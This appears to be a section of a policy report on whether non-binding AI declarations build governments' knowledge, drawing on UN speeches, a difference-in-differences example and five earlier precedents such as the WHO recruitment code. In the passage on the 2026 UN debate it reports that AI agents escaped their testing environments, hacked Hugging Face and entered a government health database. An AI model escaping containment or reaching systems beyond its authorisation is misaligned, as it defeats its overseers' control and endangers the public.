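Hearings are better evidence of learning than debates, because legislators call witnesses to question them. The number of witnesses on AI in the US Congress rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, even though the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration that year. American legislators have therefore had many more opportunities to learn about AI. The share of witnesses from industry, whose employers sell AI, grew from 13% to 37%, while academia's share fell to 15%.

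### Speeches at the United Nations

*Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) explains why researchers use UN General Debate speeches to study what states care about. The speeches are not tied to a vote, so governments have unusual freedom in what they include, but they also use the speeches to influence how others see them. A mention of AI therefore shows that a government wants to be heard on the subject, which requires some awareness of it but not much knowledge.

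In 2026, AI came up in 128 of 194 statements to the UN General Assembly. That was more than climate change or human rights, according to the Assembly's president, who said only five delegations had raised AI four years earlier (Global Issues, *The Takeaway Day 6*, 2026). Digital Watch, an observatory that follows digital policy, found AI in 39 speeches in 2023 (*AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*). For 2025, it counted separate arguments instead of speakers, dividing up the speeches with AI's help (*The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, 2025).

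| Debate | Result | Source of the count | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 5 delegations | Assembly president | OECD and UNESCO texts; ChatGPT not yet released |
| September 2023 | 39 speeches | Digital Watch | ChatGPT and the first REAIM summit, but not Bletchley |
| September 2025 | 297 of 1,281 arguments, on AI and digital issues together | Digital Watch | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and the Global Digital Compact |
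| September 2026 | 128 delegations | Assembly president | AI security incidents and the launch of the Call |

These figures come from two different sources, and Digital Watch counted speeches in 2023 but arguments in 2025, so they do not form a single series. But the rise between 2022 and 2023 is so large that a difference in counting probably doesn't explain it. The rise came before Bletchley, and Digital Watch attributes it mainly to ChatGPT. The REAIM summit in The Hague also took place in that period, but it was about military AI, and far more people had heard of ChatGPT.

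The number of speakers who raised any digital issue almost doubled before ChatGPT's release and hardly changed in the year after it. Digital Watch (2023) counted 47 in 2017, 84 in 2019, 92 in 2022 and 94 in 2023. Many governments that raised AI in 2023 had probably been discussing other digital issues already and switched to AI.

The biggest annual increase in that series, from 63 speakers in 2018 to 84 in 2019, came four months after the OECD adopted its Principles. The Principles may not explain the increase, because a UN panel on digital cooperation had also reported that summer and many of the speakers came from countries that had not adopted the OECD text. Governments have issued so many declarations on AI since 2019 that almost any rise in attention will follow one of them by a few months.

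Incidents more plausibly prompted delegations to raise AI in the 2026 debate than the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models did. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments in July and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. On 23 September, the second day of the debate, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Only 26 countries had joined the Call by 25 September, so about 100 of the delegations that raised AI had not.

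The 2024 Global Digital Compact, an earlier non-binding declaration, may have had some indirect influence. Governments agreed in the Compact to create the UN's scientific panel on AI, which published an account of the July incident just as the Assembly opened. If diplomats used that account in their ministers' speeches, the Compact indirectly helped inform them. Comparing the speeches with the panel's wording would show how many used it.

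The examples from 2025 show how much mentions of AI can differ. Barbados reported that a well-known AI platform had tried to deny access to details of the history of slavery, which suggests that someone had used the system and noticed a specific fault. Israel said that cooperating with it could bring Arab and Muslim countries technologies including AI. Guyana described plans for a large data centre. All three count as statements about AI, but only Barbados described a way it can go wrong.

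### Comparing endorsers with non-endorsers

Comparing governments that endorsed a declaration with those that did not, before and after it, is a natural way to use data on many countries, but it can mislead even a careful researcher, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 50 countries endorse a declaration and 50 do not. A researcher measures each country's institutional capacity by recording whether it has a government office responsible for AI.

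| Countries with an AI office | Endorsers (50) | Non-endorsers (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the declaration | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| At the time of the declaration | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| Two years after | 30 (60%) | 17 (34%) |

After two years, endorsers are ahead by 26 percentage points. This overstates the effect, because they were ahead by 10 points to begin with. The researcher therefore compares the changes:

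estimated effect = (60 − 20) − (34 − 10) = 40 − 24 = 16 percentage points

This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any constant gap between the groups. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same number of points without the declaration. That seems reasonable here, since neither group changed in the two years before the declaration.

Now suppose that a powerful new chatbot came out a few months before the declaration, and that some governments without an AI office immediately started planning one. Twenty of these governments endorsed the declaration and five did not, because governments that were worried about AI were also keener to sign. The researcher does not know about the plans.

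| Countries without an office at the time of the declaration | New offices among endorsers | New offices among non-endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Already planning one | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Not planning one | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Endorsers and non-endorsers with the same plans were equally likely to open an office. The declaration had no effect, and the whole 16-point gap arose because endorsers were more likely to have already planned an office. The earlier figures did not show this difference because they counted only offices that had opened.

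Researchers can use budget requests, cabinet papers or job advertisements to find out which governments already planned to create an office before they received the zero draft of the declaration. A plan that predates only the summit isn't enough, because a host may circulate the draft months earlier, and preparing a position on it could be what makes a government realise that it needs an office. Treating that government as one that was planning an office anyway would hide a real effect of the declaration. However, hosts seldom publish the date on which they sent the draft.

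The comparison can also understate a declaration's influence. The gap between the two groups shrinks if governments that did not endorse the declaration still learn from it, as some may have done at the REAIM consultations, and open offices of their own.

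## Earlier non-binding agreements and what became of them

The OECD Principles, one of the oldest AI declarations, date only from 2019, so it is too early to know whether the offices and laws that followed them will last. Governments have signed non-binding texts on other subjects for much longer, and researchers have sometimes studied what changed years later. Five cases are especially useful to compare because they required very different amounts of work from governments. Many governments wrote a national report before the 1972 environment conference, while the UN talks on geoengineering required almost no preparation.

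### Stockholm and the spread of environment ministries

In June 1972, 113 governments met in Stockholm for the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment. They adopted a declaration of 26 principles and an action plan with 109 recommendations, neither of which was binding. The UN had decided in 1968 to hold the conference, and during the more than three years of preparation, the organisers collected reports from dozens of governments on their own environmental problems.

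India's report had consequences at home before the conference began. The government set up a committee in 1970 to prepare it, and officials realized that nobody was coordinating environmental policy across ministries. In early 1972 they created a permanent committee to do so, which led to a department of the environment in 1980 and a ministry in 1985. This timing fits learning by preparation very well, because the permanent committee came after the request for a report but before any Indian delegate had heard a speech in Stockholm.

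Several other governments had acted before the conference could have influenced them. Britain created a Department of the Environment in 1970 and France an environment ministry in 1971, in response to the same public concern about pollution that made a UN conference possible. Brazil's delegates argued in Stockholm that poor countries could not put the environment before growth, yet Brazil set up an environment secretariat the following year. Its officials may have learned something at the conference, or the government may have wanted to repair its reputation abroad.

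To explain how environmental policies spread to the rest of the world, Frank, Hironaka and Schofer (2000), in *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century*, used event-history analysis. This method estimates how likely a country is to adopt something in a given year if it has not already done so. For ministries, the basic quantity is:

adoption rate = countries that create a ministry during the year / countries without one at the start of the year

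If 100 countries have no environment ministry in January and six create one by December, the rate for that year is 6%. Researchers can then ask which kinds of country have higher rates. Frank and colleagues studied five measures, including national parks, memberships of intergovernmental environmental organisations and environment ministries, and concluded that the main cause was global. They argued that over the century people came to expect every state to protect the environment, and governments took on the task whether or not their country was especially polluted.

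The effect was strongest in countries with many international ties and with what Frank and colleagues call receptor sites, such as scientific institutes that can pick up an idea from abroad and explain it to the government. The engineer whom Dana Vesk, the invented diplomat, consulted about testing played this role. A ministry in a country without such people may have nobody to interpret the same declaration.

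The sociologist Frederick Buttel objected that these measures are mostly formal, since a country can have parks and an environment ministry and still pollute as much as before. The analysis also cannot isolate the effect of the 1972 Stockholm conference. The conference happened at the same time for every country, so none can serve as a comparison group, and governments that already wanted an environmental policy were more likely to join environmental organisations.

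In *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) covered 1960 to 2009 and combined the global and domestic explanations. They argue that events at home can make a country more open to foreign pressure, capacity-building help from outside, and learning from other countries. A summary by PoliSciData gives democratisation as an example. A declaration could therefore have no effect on a dictatorship for 15 years and then influence the government that replaces it. A comparison of countries two years after the signing would not detect that later effect.

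The effects of learning are hard to separate from those of outside help. According to AidData's *Credible Commitments and Environmental Aid*, donors may give environmental aid to countries with little capacity to help them build it. If so, a country could create a new ministry because of what its officials had learned, or only because a donor would pay for it.

The Indian case is more useful for AI than the statistics because it shows who did what and when. But India's officials had about two years to write their report, while officials often have only weeks to comment on an AI declaration. The frontier AI summits do not seem to have asked participants for national reports.

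### The WHO code on recruiting health workers

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers in May 2010. For years, rich countries had been hiring doctors and nurses whom much poorer countries had paid to train. Under the code, governments should discourage active recruitment from developing countries with critical shortages. Each should also name a national authority to handle the subject and report every three years on what it has done.

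Less than a year later, for *Empirical impact evaluation of the WHO Global Code of Practice*, Edge and Hoffman (2013) surveyed people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States who regulated, made policy on or carried out the recruitment of foreign health workers. Of the 334 people they emailed, only 42 replied. Twenty-five of these (60%) believed that their colleagues did not know about the code, and 14 of the other 17 described their colleagues' awareness as extremely limited. Thirty-six respondents (86%) saw no meaningful impact from the code on their country's policies or practices.

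One Canadian respondent doubted that a hiring committee in a small town would have heard of the code, or that a committee that had would know what to do with it when urgently seeking a family doctor.

These figures are weak evidence about officials in particular, because only four respondents worked for governments, none of them in Britain. None of the four reported that colleagues knew about the code. The survey also relied on respondents' reports of what colleagues knew instead of testing the respondents' own knowledge. People who had never heard of the code were presumably less likely to reply, so awareness may have been even lower than the figures suggest.

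Edge and Hoffman attribute four reports of changed recruitment to Britain's private sector, but their table lists only one respondent from that group. This error doesn't affect the main result. Hoffman had worked in the WHO department responsible for the code while it was being developed, so he had no obvious reason to understate its influence.

Eight to ten months is a short time for a code to reach hospitals, so Tam, Edge and Hoffman repeated the survey in 2014 (*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, 2016). This time 44 of 393 people replied. Eighteen were largely unaware of the code and its impact, although they worked on subjects such as licensing foreign doctors and planning the health workforce. Twenty-one knew of no changes their country expected to make because of it. The two groups of respondents were different, so their exact percentages aren't comparable, but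 the second survey makes it harder to blame the poor result on timing.

Most governments did not fulfil the reporting duty at first. By the end of the first round in 2012, 44% of member states had named a national authority, and 37 of 193 (19%) reported that they had taken steps to carry out the code. *Migration and Workforce Planning in Medicine with Special Focus on Anesthesiology* counts 56 replies. The 37 governments therefore made up two thirds of those that replied, and a reader who saw only that figure would get a much better impression of the code.

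Reports can also come from the wrong people. A Canadian told Tam and colleagues that "those who are reporting are not those recruiting". In the United States, the code dealt with both a foreign and a domestic problem, and there was no obvious agency to handle it. One organisation had proposed an activity related to the code, but its managers at the aid agency USAID asked it to remove the proposal because USAID had no mandate for domestic issues. A US government respondent said that no national body was responsible for health workforce policy.

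In England, the Department of Health was responsible for policy on recruiting health workers from abroad. In 2001, nine years before the WHO code, it told National Health Service employers not to recruit actively from low-income countries unless the two governments had agreed to it. Recruitment agencies that broke the rules could lose the right to supply staff. Buchan, McPake and colleagues (2009), in *Does a code make a difference*, found that arrivals of foreign nurses and doctors later fell considerably, but for several reasons, including lower demand. Tam and colleagues report that the share of new doctors in Britain who had trained abroad fell from about 75% in 2003 to 45% in 2007.

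England's code came with instructions to particular employers, who had to know about it to do their jobs. Nine of the 42 people in the first WHO survey thought earlier national, regional or professional codes had already brought about the changes the WHO code was meant to encourage. If they were right, few officials would have had to learn anything new.

The two surveys probably understate the WHO code's influence, however, because they covered only four countries and ended in 2014. In 2013, Germany restricted private recruitment from countries on a WHO list of critical shortages. In 2021, eleven years after the WHO adopted its code, England revised its own to align with it. In both countries, officials writing rules needed a defensible list of countries, and the WHO had one. The code therefore influenced policy, which is different from raising awareness among the people who recruit.

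The WHO surveys would be easy to adapt to AI. Someone could email a few hundred regulators and buyers of AI systems in countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and ask what it recommends and whether they have ever used it. The survey would need to leave out the delegates who negotiated the text, because they are among the few people certain to know about it.

### UNESCO's bioethics declarations

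UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997, on genetic data in 2003, and on bioethics and human rights in 2005. The 2005 text covers subjects such as consent to medical research, protection of vulnerable people and the sharing of benefits. A committee of independent experts drafted it, and government experts then revised it in two rounds of meetings. Officials could learn from those meetings only if their government sent someone suitable.

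For *Negotiating Bioethics* (2013), the political scientist Adèle Langlois interviewed policymakers, geneticists, ethicists and others in Kenya and South Africa, which had both joined in adopting the declarations. She found limited awareness of the declarations and little sign that they had shaped national policy. In an earlier article, she compared the 2005 declaration with both countries' guidelines and practice, and concluded that such general principles need adapting to local conditions before anyone can apply them.

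This result is partly due to timing, since Kenya and South Africa both issued national guidelines on research ethics in 2004, a year before UNESCO's main declaration. Ethics committees could also consult the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which dates from 1964 and gives doctors more direct guidance on experiments with patients. An official with a question about a drug trial had little reason to look in the UNESCO text. Even many similarities between that text and national policy would therefore be poor evidence of influence.

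UNESCO responded partly by helping governments set up national bioethics committees and train their members. This made a specific body responsible for bioethics in those countries, which the declaration alone had not done.

Evidence from two countries is not enough to judge three declarations, and people who don't know a text by name may still use guidance based on it. But the study is a warning for AI policy. Officials who want wording on testing or human oversight can already choose from more than a dozen international texts, so they may not need to read the next declaration.

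### The UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace

Training played a larger part in the UN's talks on cyberspace than in any of the other cases. In 2015, experts from 20 governments proposed 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online, such as not attacking each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Most countries had no seat in that group. The General Assembly then set up an open-ended working group for all member states, which first met in September 2019 and continued under a second mandate until July 2025.

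Small countries still lacked the means to take part after the talks were opened up. GFCE (2021), a forum that coordinates cybersecurity training, described many developing and small states as largely inactive in cyber diplomacy. They had few staff and little money, which they understandably devoted to subjects that seemed more essential.

To help with this, a group of donor governments started a fellowship that pays for women diplomats, mostly from small and developing states, to attend the talks, and gives them training and senior mentors. According to GFCE's *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship*, the current programme has supported more than 120 women from 55 countries. UNIDIR trained 40 fellows from 34 states over four days, ending on 3 July, shortly before they joined their delegations for the working group's last session (UNIDIR, 2025).

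The fellowship changed who attended the talks. EU Cyber Direct's *Good Cyber Story* reports that 35 fellows took part, and that women made 42% of all interventions in the February 2020 session. At least one woman had a speaking role in 54% of delegations. UNIDIR's *Gender in Cyber Diplomacy Factsheet* (2023) reports that women made up 32% of the working group's 414 participants and led 24% of delegations. These percentages measure different things, so the differences between them do not show the fellowship's effect.

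They also do not show what the fellows learned. Cybil Portal's *Women and International Security in Cyberspace Fellowship* lists attendance at negotiations and a programme of workshops among the outcomes. A diplomat who speaks has at least helped to deliver a national position, which takes more than awareness of the issue, but she may be reading a colleague's statement. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation that tested fellows before and after the fellowship, or compared them with applicants who did not get a place. Such a comparison would be fairly easy if the organisers had more qualified applicants than places.

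National positions on how international law applies to cyberspace are better evidence of expertise, because governments need lawyers and technical staff to write them. More than 30 countries have now published one, as have the African Union and the European Union. Costa Rica, which has no armed forces and a small foreign ministry, published its position in 2023. The working group may have helped, but Costa Rican officials already had reason to take cyberattacks seriously. In 2022, criminals paralysed many of the government's computer systems, and the president declared a national emergency.

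The African Union's position covers 55 countries, but officials in many of them may have contributed little to it. Small states that rely on a regional declaration about autonomous weapons have the same problem.

The working group also created a directory where each government can name contacts for cyber incidents, and more than 100 governments have done so. This is a modest achievement, but each of those governments now has someone officially responsible for answering calls about incidents, and the role remains to be filled when that person changes posts.

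Experts and delegates in a webinar summarised by Digital Watch praised the talks for the unprecedented participation of developing countries and the agreement on a final report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the record of 20 years of cyber diplomacy "arguably unimpressive", but thought capacity building was probably its greatest tangible achievement. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that several developing countries were still pointing to their limited capacity at the end of the talks. Governments broadly supported a voluntary checklist of practical actions but only agreed to keep discussing it.

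All this was expensive. Between 2016 and 2024, Australia alone funded 156 cyber projects worth $71.9 million, an average of about $460,000 each, according to DFAT's *Capacity building*. The programme paid for much more than diplomacy, but the figures give an idea of the scale. The Carnegie Endowment warns that the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the biggest actors in cyber diplomacy, are now cutting their assistance programmes and diplomatic staff.

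The cyber talks are probably the closest precedent for AI, since the two subjects overlap and UNIDIR trains diplomats in both. UNIDIR now runs a Women in AI Fellowship, which received more than 200 applications from 100 countries in 2026. Its fellows gave very positive feedback, but this doesn't measure how much they learned. The main difference between the cyber talks and AI summits is how often delegates meet. The second cyber mandate included 11 substantive sessions in under five years, so delegates could come back and ask better questions, while AI summits have usually lasted a few days and taken place about once a year.

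### The failed resolutions on geoengineering

If officials learn mainly by preparing for negotiations and arguing in them, they should learn nearly as much when the talks fail as when they end in agreement. The attempts to pass a UN resolution on geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) are a good test of this.

In March 2019, Switzerland and about ten other countries proposed a resolution to the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi. It covered removing carbon dioxide from the air and a very different technology, solar radiation modification, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. According to the Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution*, the draft asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to assess the science and possible ways to govern both technologies.

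The sponsors later offered to settle for a compilation of information. Scientific American reported that the United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil still blocked the text. Switzerland withdrew it on 13 March for lack of consensus, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights for Wednesday, 13 March 2019* (2019).

A month later, Pasztor (2019) argued in *Recalibrating our work after the UNEA resolution* that the attempt had still been useful because it started a multilateral conversation. He also saw a serious lack of shared understanding of the technologies and of who should decide about them. He was likely to welcome such a conversation because he led an organisation that existed to promote it. His admission that governments understood so little is more convincing because it did not reflect well on his own work.

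Switzerland tried again in 2024, this time with Monaco. The best evidence of what had changed is *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* (Legal Planet, 2024), by McLaren and Corry, who observed both negotiations. Many more countries took part. Senegal, Kenya, Cameroon, Djibouti and South Africa spoke, as did at least six countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The African governments appointed a formal representative. Their environment ministers had agreed in August 2023 to call for a global mechanism for the "non-use" of solar radiation modification.

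After five years and two negotiations, these governments were more aware of the issue than in 2019, and African governments had a common position, which is part of institutional capacity. But officials were much clearer about what they wanted than about the science, and most of the participating countries still indicated that they did not know enough about the technology, especially its risks.

It is harder to show that the 2019 negotiation caused this. After governments failed to request an expert report, UNEP commissioned one anyway, so the negotiation may have informed later delegates indirectly. But an American start-up had released balloons in Mexico to test the idea, and Mexico's delegates described the launches as a violation of sovereignty. They would probably have spoken up in 2024 even without the earlier talks.

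The people who took part in 2019 also may not have passed on what they knew. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Senegal had co-sponsored the first resolution, but soldiers overthrew the governments of all but Senegal between 2020 and 2023. It is unclear who in those countries still remembered, five years later, whatever their delegates had learned in Nairobi.

Switzerland itself seems to have learned to distinguish between the two technologies. Pasztor had observed that calling both "geoengineering" hid the differences between their risks, and the 2024 draft covered only solar radiation modification. However, opponents had demanded separate treatment in 2019, so the Swiss may have changed the text either because they agreed or because they needed votes.

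The second attempt failed too. Malay Mail (2024) reported that the original draft would have set up an expert group to examine the technology's possible applications, risks and ethics. By the end, the chairs proposed only that UNEP write a paper on options for an information repository. African delegates feared that even this proposal might make experiments look legitimate, while the Americans did not want governments to submit material before neutral scientific information was available. Almost everyone wanted more information, but they disagreed about what counted as knowledge and who should collect it.

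A successful request for a study can eventually lead to a binding treaty. *The Role of the United Nations Environment Assembly in Emerging Issues*, by Perrez (2020), a Swiss environmental diplomat, compares geoengineering with mercury pollution. Governments asked UNEP to assess mercury in 2001, received the assessment the next year, agreed in 2009 to negotiate a treaty, and adopted the Minamata Convention in 2013. The assessment gave supporters of a treaty evidence for their case. But a change of government also mattered, because the United States opposed a binding agreement until the Obama administration took office in 2009.

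For AI, the comparison suggests that an agreed scientific study may be more useful than strong wording, as long as governments accept who writes it. The Bletchley signatories avoided some of the trouble seen in Nairobi by supporting a scientific report before most governments had fixed positions on frontier AI.

### Comparing the conditions

The cases differ in whether governments had to prepare at home, whether anyone paid for training, whether governments reported back, and whether a domestic body was responsible for the subject.

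| Case | National preparation | Funding and training | Follow-up reporting | Domestic owner | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 1972 | National reports from dozens of governments | Some aid, mostly later | Little | New bodies in India and elsewhere | More institutional capacity, over decades |
| WHO code, 2010 | No national report required | Little | Every three years, with 56 replies in the first round | 44% of members named an authority | Low awareness in four rich countries; some later use in national rules |
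| UNESCO bioethics, 1997–2005 | Optional work on drafts | Help for national committees, mostly later | Little | Existing research ethics bodies | Little sign of use in Kenya and South Africa |
| Cyber talks, 2019–2025 | Optional, but with many sessions to prepare for | Fellowships and donor projects | Voluntary | Contact points in more than 100 countries | Wider participation and more national positions; knowledge untested |
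| Geoengineering, 2019 and 2024 | None required | Little | None | Rare; African ministers took a joint position | More awareness and firmer positions; little factual knowledge |

Five cases are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the cases also differ in subject, decade and the countries that researchers studied. We also know much more about some cases than others. Nobody tested officials' knowledge in any of the five, so a good result for one case may only mean that researchers looked for something easier to find.

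Still, the WHO code suggests that reporting alone is not enough. It had the most formal reporting duty of the five, yet about seven in ten governments did not reply in the first round, and the officials who did reply could not always change recruitment. A reporting duty probably helps most where the same office writes the report and runs the policy.

Having a domestic body responsible for an agreement seems to matter more, though the evidence can mislead. England's health department could give instructions to employers, and India's coordinating committee remained in place after the delegates came home. But governments that care about a subject are also more likely to give it an office, so their concern may explain the results. The American experience with the WHO code is more persuasive because the United States had plenty of money and expertise, yet neither its foreign aid agency nor its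 domestic system, which nobody was in charge of, took responsibility for the code.

Training seems mainly to help small countries join the talks. It depends on donors, who can withdraw at short notice, and nobody has measured its effect on knowledge. One very good example supports requiring countries to prepare, but we do not know how many of the other national reports for Stockholm led to anything.

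Geoengineering does not fit the four conditions well. Governments had almost no required preparation, training or follow-up, yet many more of them took part the second time. They seem to have paid attention because they thought they had something to lose. Latin American governments likewise read the REAIM Blueprint closely when they saw a reference to nuclear weapons in it. Officials may study a text harder if they fear it, but they will mostly study the parts that threaten them.

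The AI declarations meet these conditions unevenly. UNESCO's readiness assessments come closest because they combine outside help, work at home and a published report. REAIM's regional consultations gave officials questions to answer beforehand, and its 2026 text recommends a national focal point, but governments do not have to report whether they appointed one. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026 agreed to publish some of their evaluation findings, which may help officials elsewhere, but they set no date.
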